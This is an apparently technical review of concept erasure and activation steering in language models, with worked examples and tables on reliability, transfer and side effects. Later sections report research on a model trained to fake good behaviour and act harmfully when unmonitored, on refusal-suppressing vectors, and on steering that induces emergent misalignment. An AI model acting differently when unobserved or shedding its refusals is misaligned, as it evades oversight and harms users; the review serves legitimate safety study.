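A test on real biographies showed a similar pattern. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations and measured how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Erasure makes the average activations of men and women equal overall, but not necessarily within each profession. In the example above, people with $y=1$ end up at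 0.2 or 1.8 depending on $z$, and a refitted classifier can use such differences.

Damage to correlated attributes also matters for amnesic probing. To measure how much language models depend on parts of speech, *LEACE* erased them at the input of every layer, fitting each layer's map after applying the earlier ones, since each erasure changes the activations that follow. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing equally many random directions had no effect. An older method, which also makes the class averages equal but doesn't account for correlations among the activation's coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24. Anyone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The LEACE figure may also be too high, because it includes damage to anything correlated with parts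 of speech.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, propose to measure this damage directly. Their score for the effect of erasing concept $i$ on concept $j$ is

$$1 - \frac{m_j(\text{after erasing } i)}{m_j(\text{before})},$$

where $m_j$ is how much better a probe predicts concept $j$ than a constant guess does. They use it to train a transformation that separates the unwanted concept from the task before the erasure. Across several data sets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, with about as much of the concept remaining. The score covers only concepts for which the researcher has labels.

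### Preserving a chosen task

If researchers know which attribute they want to keep, they can write it into the equations. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE (SPLICE in one version of the paper). Like LEACE, it looks for the linear map $P$ that changes activations least while removing their covariance with the concept. It adds the condition that their covariance with a chosen task label must stay the same:

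$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

In the two-coordinate example, the two covariances are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$. The only map that meets both conditions is

$$(z,y) \;\mapsto\; \frac{y - 0.8z}{0.36}\,(0.8,\;1).$$

This is LEACE's cleaned attribute again, divided by 0.36 and copied into both coordinates. The division amplifies what was left enough to bring its covariance with $y$ back to 1, but the second coordinate is now $\pm0.56$ for most inputs and $\pm5$ for the rest.

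Some amplification is unavoidable. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a lower bound for any linear map that keeps one direction $u$ and deletes another direction $v$, both of length 1 and with cosine $\rho$. The vector $u - \rho v$ has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the map must send it to $u$, which has length 1. So the map stretches some activations by at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

For the two covariances in the example, the cosine is about 0.976 and the factor is about 4.6. If the two directions coincide, no such map exists.

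The example also explains a theorem by Holstege and colleagues. A new linear classifier trained on the erased activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whether LEACE or SPLINCE was used, because it can undo the rescaling by changing its weights. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only if the classifier is regularized or the later weights stay fixed, as they normally do in a language model.

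To test the second case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models to stop them from choosing "he" or "she" based on stereotypes, as with "plumber" and "nurse", while keeping the gender that is part of a word's meaning, as with "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

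| Model | Effect of | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Fact | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE left the effect of factual gender stronger than LEACE did in every model, which Holstege and colleagues count as a success. But in both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE also made that effect more than 50% stronger than it was originally. If the goal is to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, LEACE came closer in two of the three models.

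SPLINCE did better than LEACE on a profession task with a regularized classifier, and its advantage grew with the correlation between profession and gender. It sometimes fails in middle layers. Holstege and colleagues suggest the directions a model uses there may not be the ones that covary with the task label. The method also protects only the task someone has specified and labelled.

### Nonlinear erasers

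A different set of methods tries to remove what LEACE leaves behind. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network $f$ to recognize the concept, with $f(x)=0$ where the network is undecided, and moves each activation towards that boundary:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

It then trains a new network and repeats. For the classes at $\pm1$ and $\pm3$, a suitable network is $f(x) = x^2 - 4$. One step moves 1 to 2.5 and 3 to about 2.17, and a second step moves them to 2.05 and 2.01. The negative points move similarly towards $-2$. The classes become almost indistinguishable, but each activation keeps its sign, which might encode something else. A linear projection would have to delete the whole coordinate, including the sign.

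This approach is weak because each step removes only what the current network has found. *LEACE* notes that earlier nonlinear erasers, built to defeat one family of classifiers, often failed against another. The paper conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, avoid dependence on a particular classifier by comparing whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, works in four steps:

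1. Choose how many dimensions, $r$, to keep.
2. Start from a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns, and project each activation with $UU^\top$.
3. Adjust $U$ by gradient descent to shrink the difference between the classes after projection, with a penalty that keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of length 1.
4. Replace $UU^\top$ by the nearest exact projection.

The difference in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares how similar activations are within each class with how similar they are across classes, where similarity falls off smoothly with distance. With this similarity function, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is a much stronger requirement than equal averages, or even equal averages and variances. For instance, a class split equally between $-1$ and $1$ has the same average and variance as a class with half its activations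 at $0$ and a quarter at each of $\pm\sqrt2$, but the discrepancy between them is not zero.

In practice LEOPARD can miss a small difference in averages, so one version applies a form of LEACE first. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that LEOPARD achieves better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods on many standard tests with word vectors, biographies and tweets.

LEOPARD is based on the assumption that the concept lies entirely within a linear subspace that can be removed. If other attributes share that subspace, removing it removes them too. A projection preserves the distance between two activations only if they differ solely in the dimensions it keeps, so Saillenfest and Lemberger's argument that projection preserves distances holds only in that case. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, so no choice of $r$ is best for every purpose.

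### Keeping edits near natural activations

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space, close to a curved surface of much lower dimension. Their hypothesis is that an edit does less damage if it moves an activation along this surface than if it pushes the activation off it. They call their method MANCE, for manifold-aware concept erasure. It edits each activation in up to 60 small rounds:

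1. Train a neural network to recognize the concept in the activations as they now stand. Retrain it every eight rounds.
2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations, and use SVD to find the directions in which those neighbours differ most.
3. Take the direction that would change the network's answer fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those local directions, giving more weight to the ones with more spread.
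4. Reduce the activation's component along the result, but move it by no more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the spread step described earlier.

Avitan and colleagues tested linear concept erasure in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired one of 13 language models with one of three concepts, and the other 80 involved attributes of faces in an image model. In each setting, they also tracked at least one attribute that should survive, such as a person's profession when the target was gender. They then measured how much of the target remained when accuracy on the other attributes could fall by at most one percentage point, or at most five.

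For the language models, the table shows a new neural network's accuracy on the erased concept, in points above always guessing the larger class. The number in brackets is how many settings the method stayed within the limit in. Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear eraser.

| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39) |
| *Shielded Representations* | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
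| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to the surface | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

With the looser limit, the network could recover almost nothing after MANCE++. These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round for each setting using the same test data on which they report the results, which favours methods with many rounds. The same network also missed information about gender in Gemma-3-12B. Avitan and colleagues also give conflicting counts of how often Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit, 13 settings in one place and all 39 in another.

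The fourth row is meant to show what the restriction to the surface adds, but the unrestricted version also drops MANCE's cap on how far each activation moves. It instead multiplies each activation's component along the erasure direction by 29.31, the average multiplier in MANCE. If the cap were 0.5 and two activations had components of 0.01 and 1, MANCE would multiply them by 50 and 0.5, so both would move by 0.5. The unrestricted version would multiply both by the average, 25.25, so the first would move by about 0.25 and the second by 25.25. Some of the damage in the unrestricted version may therefore come from oversized steps rather than from leaving the surface.

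Correlated attributes are difficult for MANCE++ too. In the face data, the correlation between being male and wearing lipstick has a magnitude of about 0.8, the same as between $z$ and $y$ in the earlier example. When the attributes to preserve were the five least correlated with the target, MANCE++ kept the loss within one point for 39 of 40 targets. When they were the five most correlated, MANCE++ did so for only 19 of 40 targets, and Obliviator for two.

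MANCE needs enough natural activations near each one it edits, and its local estimate of the surface becomes unreliable where they are sparse or the surface bends sharply. Like PCA, it relies on variance, so it barely acts on a concept stored along a direction with little local variance. It takes about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and has to search for neighbours again for every new input. Avitan and colleagues measured only what a probe could detect about the attributes they chose to track. They did not put the edited activations back into the language models to see how the text changed.

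## On which inputs a steering vector works

Unlike LEACE, a steering vector shifts activations by the same amount on every input. The result depends on where each activation started and on what else the vector contains, so a vector that works on one prompt can have the opposite effect on another.

### Building a vector, with numbers

The standard method is contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The model reads each question twice, once with each answer appended, and the researcher records the activation at the answer token in one layer. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the two activations for question $i$, the vector is

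$$v = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right) = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-.$$

To steer, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \lambda v$. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ gives a stronger push, and a negative one pushes against the behaviour.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The second records the format, with 1 for the word "Yes" and −1 for "No". In the fitting data, "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour in 80% of the questions. The average activation is then $(1, 0.6)$ for answers that show the behaviour and $(-1, -0.6)$ for the others, so

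$$v = (2,\; 1.2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the steering vector adds $(1, 0.6)$ to every activation. The researcher wanted to change only the first coordinate, but the vector also changes the second, which pushes the model towards the word "Yes".

Now suppose the model's preference for the behaviour is $h_1 + 2h_2$ when "Yes" shows the behaviour and $h_1 - 2h_2$ when "No" does. Steering changes this preference by $1 + 1.2 = 2.2$ on the first kind of question and by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ on the second.

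| New questions | Average change | Share that move the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" shows the behaviour in 80% | 1.72 | 20% |
| "Yes" shows the behaviour in 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| "No" always shows the behaviour | −0.2 | 100% |

In the second row, the average is well above zero even though steering backfires on half of the questions. A researcher who looked only at averages would not notice the problem until the third row.

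### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input. They fitted vectors for 40 data sets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or risky tendencies, and tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the score (logit) of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer. They did this with the vector multiplied by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the difference in scores as the multiplier increased. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

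The slopes varied widely within every data set, and in several, almost half were negative. Behaviours that were hard to steer often had two clusters of questions, as in the example above, and sometimes one cluster moved the wrong way.

Balancing the fitting data so that "Yes" and "No" cancel out may not be enough to fix the problem in this example. Tan and colleagues had already balanced their data this way, for both "Yes" and "No" and the option letters "A" and "B", but the vectors still steered better towards one word or letter than the other. In some data sets, this explained much of the variation between questions. The letter that the vectors steered better towards differed between data sets.

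Balancing removes the answer word's contribution from the vector only if the word adds the same amount to every activation. If "Yes" adds more after some questions than after others, part of its contribution remains after averaging. That could explain the results, but so could later layers responding more strongly to a push towards one answer, even if the vector contains no trace of the word.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar spread in 36 of these data sets with the same Llama model. The score difference moved the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and the share in individual data sets ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures include any change in the score difference, even if the model still picks the same answer. A fall from 3 to 2.8 therefore counts as a failure, and a small rise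 counts as a success.

### Predicting reliability from the fitting data

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, made public in 2026), Braun investigated whether researchers can predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. Braun fitted each vector on 250 pairs of activations, tested it on 500 other questions, and then compared the results with two geometric properties of the fitting data.

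One property is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate when projected onto the line through their averages. Braun measures this with

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages of the projected groups and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. Data sets that scored higher on either property had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant.

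Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The steering vector is the average of the differences, which partly cancel when they point in many directions. The typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a data set had the same length, the average cosine between a difference and the vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable data sets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

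This cancellation also makes the result for effect size harder to interpret. Low agreement produces a shorter vector, and Braun normally used a multiplier of 1 for every behaviour, so the shorter vector gave a weaker push. That would reduce the average effect even if the direction were perfect. A weaker push would not by itself make more questions move the wrong way, so the correlation between agreement and the share of questions that do is better evidence for Braun's explanation.

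More data of the same kind would probably not help, because for most data sets the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Braun also tried seven formats for the fitting prompts, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format was clearly better than the others. With each format, between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way.

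The prompts with instructions or examples raised directional agreement without making steering more reliable. Format can also explain this. Suppose the fitting data are balanced and the differences are $(2, 6)$ and $(2, -6)$, so their average is $(2, 0)$ and the agreement is 0.32. Putting one instruction before every positive prompt and its opposite before every negative one might add a third coordinate of 20 to each difference. The average would then be $(2, 0, 20)$ and the agreement would rise to 0.96, although the behaviour's coordinate would still be 2. Agreement can therefore help compare behaviours when the prompt format is fixed, but a researcher can't improve a vector just by finding prompts whose differences agree more.

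Braun also projected the activations onto directions from two trained linear classifiers. Even the activations for hard-to-steer behaviours then separated with little or no overlap. But Braun trained the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, which have 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so this result doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly along some direction that averaging misses. Testing for such a direction would require new activations.

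### New instructions and new test sets

The fitting and test questions in these experiments came from the same data sets. Tan and colleagues also tested changed prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). The effects were weaker on average with the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

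Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts, though the correlation between transfer and the difference in behaviour was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

Whether a steering vector transfers to a different collection of questions can depend on how the researcher computes it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used 256 training examples, with the harmless-but-refused requests drawn from the PHTest collection, and also tested the vectors on ORBench. One method used a difference of means. Another adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make helpful answers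 more likely. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Difference of means, PHTest → ORBench | Optimized vector, PHTest → ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | +8 → +15 | +4 → −21 |
| Qwen, 7B | +10 → +34 | +4 → −2 |
| Llama, 3B | +32 → +31 | +16 → +2 |
| Gemma, 2B | +18 → +19 | +14 → +16 |

The difference of means worked on both collections in all four models, while the optimized vector clearly carried over only in Gemma. Gains were larger on ORBench partly because there was more room for improvement. Without steering, the 8B Llama model answered 84% of the PHTest requests but only 43% of the ORBench requests.

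### Other models

A steering method can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. None of the three is difference-of-means steering:

- DoLa adds no vector. It compares the next-word probabilities in the final layer with those readable from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen most.
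- A function vector comes from prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals. The researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over these prompts, adds the averages together, and adds the sum to the activation on a prompt without examples.
- A task vector is the whole activation at one layer on a prompt with five examples. It replaces the activation on a prompt without examples.

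DoLa's original results covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised accuracy on single-answer questions from 26% to 32% for the original 7B Llama and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. The other eight models' scores stayed the same or fell. DoLa relies on the correct answer gaining probability gradually across the layers, but in these models the correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one gave little information.

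Da Silva and colleagues tested the two vector methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples in its prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached at least half, or at least 90%, of that accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
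| Function vectors, after a search for better settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination, and those from after the search also use the best multiplier and number of heads. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a small number of heads carry out a task, which was not always true. For capitals in a 7B Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

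The results apply only indirectly to difference-of-means steering. Researchers compute function vectors and task vectors without subtracting a contrasting set of prompts, so both retain whatever the example prompts have in common. But all three methods use one vector for every input and require the researcher to choose a layer and usually a strength. Settings that work in one model may fail in another.

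Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. However, they chose the best layer separately for each model and fitted a new vector in each, so this result does not imply that a method's default settings will work in a new model.

### Vectors fitted on a single example

Researchers don't always have hundreds of contrasting examples. If a model hides a harmful behaviour, they may have no prompt that brings it out. Dunefsky, in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, instead uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes a chosen response more or less likely on one prompt.

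One test used a model that other researchers had trained to fake good behaviour. In made-up scenarios, it chose a harmful action if the text implied that nobody was monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. Dunefsky fitted each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well, then tried it on the rest.

| Prompts where the model normally chooses | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
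| The harmless action | 93.4% switch | 1.1% switch |
| The harmful action | 15.9% switch | 83.4% switch |

The vector therefore worked in both directions on prompts it had not been fitted on. The model's creators had earlier computed a vector as a difference of means, using only prompts where the model behaved well. Both adding and subtracting that vector made the model choose harmful actions.

The table gives results for the best vector, but the effect varied with the training prompt. The typical vector still did well if it was long enough. The effects of vectors meant to control whether a model refuses requests varied much more. Dunefsky suggests trying a vector on a few validation prompts before relying on it. Goyal and Daumé's optimized vectors, trained on far more examples, often failed on a second test set, so even with more data, optimization does not guarantee that a vector will transfer.

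### From harmful code to answers about other subjects

The fake-good-behaviour test measured the same choice in new scenarios. Other vectors change answers on subjects unrelated to the fitting prompt. The background is emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions.

In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky tested whether steering vectors that promote malicious code also cause misaligned answers to questions that aren't about code. Each of four vectors made Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct more likely to write one particular piece of malicious code after one programming prompt. Because these vectors often made the model refuse to answer, Dunefsky combined each with a second vector that suppresses refusals. The steered model then answered eight open-ended questions, such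 as what it would do as ruler of the world.

Words beginning with "surveil" appeared in 2, 27, 18 and 10 of 100 answers to that question with the four vectors, and in none with the refusal-suppressing vector alone or without steering. Testing that vector alone matters because suppressing refusals could itself have made the answers worse. Suppressing refusals did account for some other changes. On a question about gender roles, stereotyped words were about as common with the refusal-suppressing vector alone as with some of the code vectors.

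The four code vectors had cosines between 0.22 and 0.37 with one another. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions would have cosines near zero, so the vectors are related, but they are far from being a single "misalignment direction". The effect also depended on steering strength. One vector produced answers about suppressing dissent at moderate strength, but code and talk of hacking at high strength. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that weak steering adds only what fits the question, a general tendency to do harm, while strong steering overrides the question and brings in the original task.

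Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, obtained broad effects with a difference of means. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code and gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same 6,000 programming prompts. They subtracted the original's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model's activations. Because the prompts were the same, the vector could not include differences in prompt format, but it could include anything that fine-tuning had changed.

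Six models were tested on two sets of harmful requests. On one set, the share of answers that were coherent and that a judge model rated as harmful was at most 2.9% without steering and between 11.2% and 57.5% with it. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, so the effect depends on what the model learned and not just on adding a vector.

Steering also produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning itself in every model. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify the risk, but the comparison is uneven because they used a multiplier of 3, which pushes activations at the chosen layers three times as far as fine-tuning had moved them on average. When they varied the strength in the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested, the share of harmful answers was 0.3% at a multiplier of 1 and 37.4% at 2.5. It was zero at 5, but only because the model had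 almost stopped producing coherent text, and just 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence check.

The two experiments measure different things. Dunefsky's questions were harmless, so the model had to bring up the harmful content itself. Cao and colleagues' requests were already harmful, so a vector that only weakened refusals could explain much of their result. They cite an earlier study that found little spread between subjects with other vectors, and suggest that how researchers construct the vector may explain the disagreement.

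Whether this spread is generalization or an off-target effect depends on what the researcher was trying to change. If the researcher only wanted to study malicious code, a change in answers about politics is off-target. The spread is welcome for Dunefsky's purpose, which was to find a general direction for misalignment, because subtracting such a direction might suppress many kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The experiment with malicious code tested only adding the vectors, so it does not establish that subtracting them would have this effect. The fake-good-behaviour test included subtraction, but only for one kind of choice in one model.

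### Conditions that favour transfer

A difference-of-means vector is most likely to work on new prompts if its fitting pairs agree in direction under a fixed prompt format and the model already behaves similarly with the old and new prompts. The researcher also has to choose the layer and strength on the model being steered. Braun tested agreement only on new questions from the same data sets, so agreement may not predict transfer to other kinds of prompts. Tan and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the questions in multiple-choice form. Neither study covers long conversations or open-ended writing, and their chat models date from 2023 and early 2024. It is also untested whether agreement or separation can predict the success of a vector fitted on one example, where there is only one prompt to measure.

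## Which other behaviours a steering vector changes

A vector that reliably produces the intended behaviour can still change others. Researchers usually find these side effects after steering, and only on the few measures they thought to check. To look for them more systematically, Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours one at a time and scored every answer for all 67, which required about 128,000 generated answers per model.

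### One entry of the cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included empathy, use of analogies, making small changes to code, and strictness in refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts.

They then tried each vector on 96 prompts in six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and messages from upset users. The variety matters because a behaviour can change only where it could appear, and a request to fix code rarely calls for empathy. For each prompt they generated four answers at each of five strengths, spread over the widest range in which the text stayed coherent. A separate language model rated nearly all the behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

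An entry in the cross-effect matrix describes how steering behaviour $i$ changes behaviour $j$. For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of $j$ as the strength increased, and took its slope $\beta_{ijp}$. They then averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \beta_{ijp}.$$

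Suppose the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 in steps of 0.02, and the average rating for expertise falls from 2.5 to 2.1 in steps of 0.1. The slope is $-0.1/0.02 = -5$. Multiplying it by the range of 0.08 gives an entry of −0.4, which means the average rating falls by 0.4 points between the lowest and highest strengths.

Vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. For these vectors, 33–50% of the effects on other behaviours were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In a small check, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Steering Gemma-3-4B to clearly explain its policies also made it volunteer more suggestions. This was the largest side effect in that model, at more than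 one point.

The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

Ong and colleagues checked the ratings with a second judge model, which largely agreed with the first. One of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores but after a language model had drafted the ratings. These ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four of the 15 behaviours. The matrix is therefore better evidence of what a judge model would notice than of what users would notice.

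### Elaboration and terseness

Many of these side effects follow a single pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors make a model elaborate, so that it gives more examples, explains things step by step and suggests further actions, while others make it terse. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its ratings for initiative by 0.90 points and for giving examples by 0.92.

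A judge that rates longer answers higher could produce the same pattern, so Ong and colleagues looked for it in answers from the unsteered models. The main pattern accounted for only 9–10% of the variance in the ratings of those answers. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects.

Testing whether a vector makes a model more or less talkative would catch much of the total change but miss many individual effects. About half of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than a change in talkativeness. This was especially true of safety-related behaviours in the two Gemma models.

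### Why cosine similarity is a poor warning

A common precaution is to check that a new steering vector has a cosine near zero with the vectors for behaviours that should stay the same. This doesn't establish that the new vector is safe to use, because the check doesn't account for what happens after the vector is added to the model's activations.

Let $v_i$ be the steering vector for behaviour $i$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the later layers, which describes how they transform a small change in the activation. Let $g_j$ be the direction that increases behaviour $j$ at a later layer. For a small strength $\alpha$, the effect on behaviour $j$ is approximately

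$$\alpha\, g_j^\top J v_i.$$

The cosine between two steering vectors of length 1 is $v_j^\top v_i$. It is proportional to the effect of steering with $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ if the later layers only rescale the vector and the direction that steers behaviour $j$ is also its readout direction, but neither condition has to hold.

Suppose one vector steers thoroughness and another steers the disclosure of uncertainty. Let both the steering and reading directions be $(1,0)$ for thoroughness and $(0,1)$ for disclosure, and let

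$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Increasing thoroughness by one unit through steering raises disclosure by 0.5, while increasing disclosure by one unit lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so it doesn't predict either effect.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Ong and colleagues found this reversal in Gemma-3-4B. Steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, and steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. Most of these pairs kept their opposite signs in further tests. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so its sign can match only one of the two effects in each such pair.

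Most pairs had matching signs, so reversals are only part of the problem. Some behaviours are also much easier to change than others, whichever vector is used. Which behaviour was affected explained 34–49% of the variance in the size of the effects on its own. A symmetric measure can't represent the fact that initiative changes easily while another behaviour hardly changes at all.

Ordinary cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in the effects, depending on the model. The best of several corrected versions reached 23%. The best version also differed between models, and a user couldn't have known which to choose without measuring the side effects first.

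Results for refusal are harder to reconcile. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, across six models, a vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction predicted how steering changed compliance with harmful requests, and that vectors pointing against this direction made models comply more. Ong and colleagues found no such link in their three models, where the correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.22. The correlation would have to be clearly positive for the cosine to be a useful safety check.

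Both results could be right for their own settings, because the two studies used different prompts and steered different traits. The first study used prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and its vectors covered traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Ong and colleagues rated refusals on their six sets of mostly ordinary prompts and steered many everyday qualities. A vector that points strongly against the refusal direction deserves suspicion, but a cosine near zero with that direction is no evidence that the vector is safe.

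### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method estimates the two quantities that cosine similarity leaves out. It uses only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model and has three steps:

1. Fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering layer from the activation at the steering layer. This stands in for $J$.
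2. At that later layer, train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's rating of each behaviour. This stands in for $g_j$.
3. Forecast the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as $r_j^\top W v_i$.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a vector's side effects without using data on those effects. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking. The researchers included only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably.

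| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the map $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Forecast with the map $W$ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity in all three models, but much less accurate than the data would allow. Predicting that a vector will have the same effects as a similar one works better, but it requires many vectors to have been measured already.

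For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity got 66–75% right on its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The method has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

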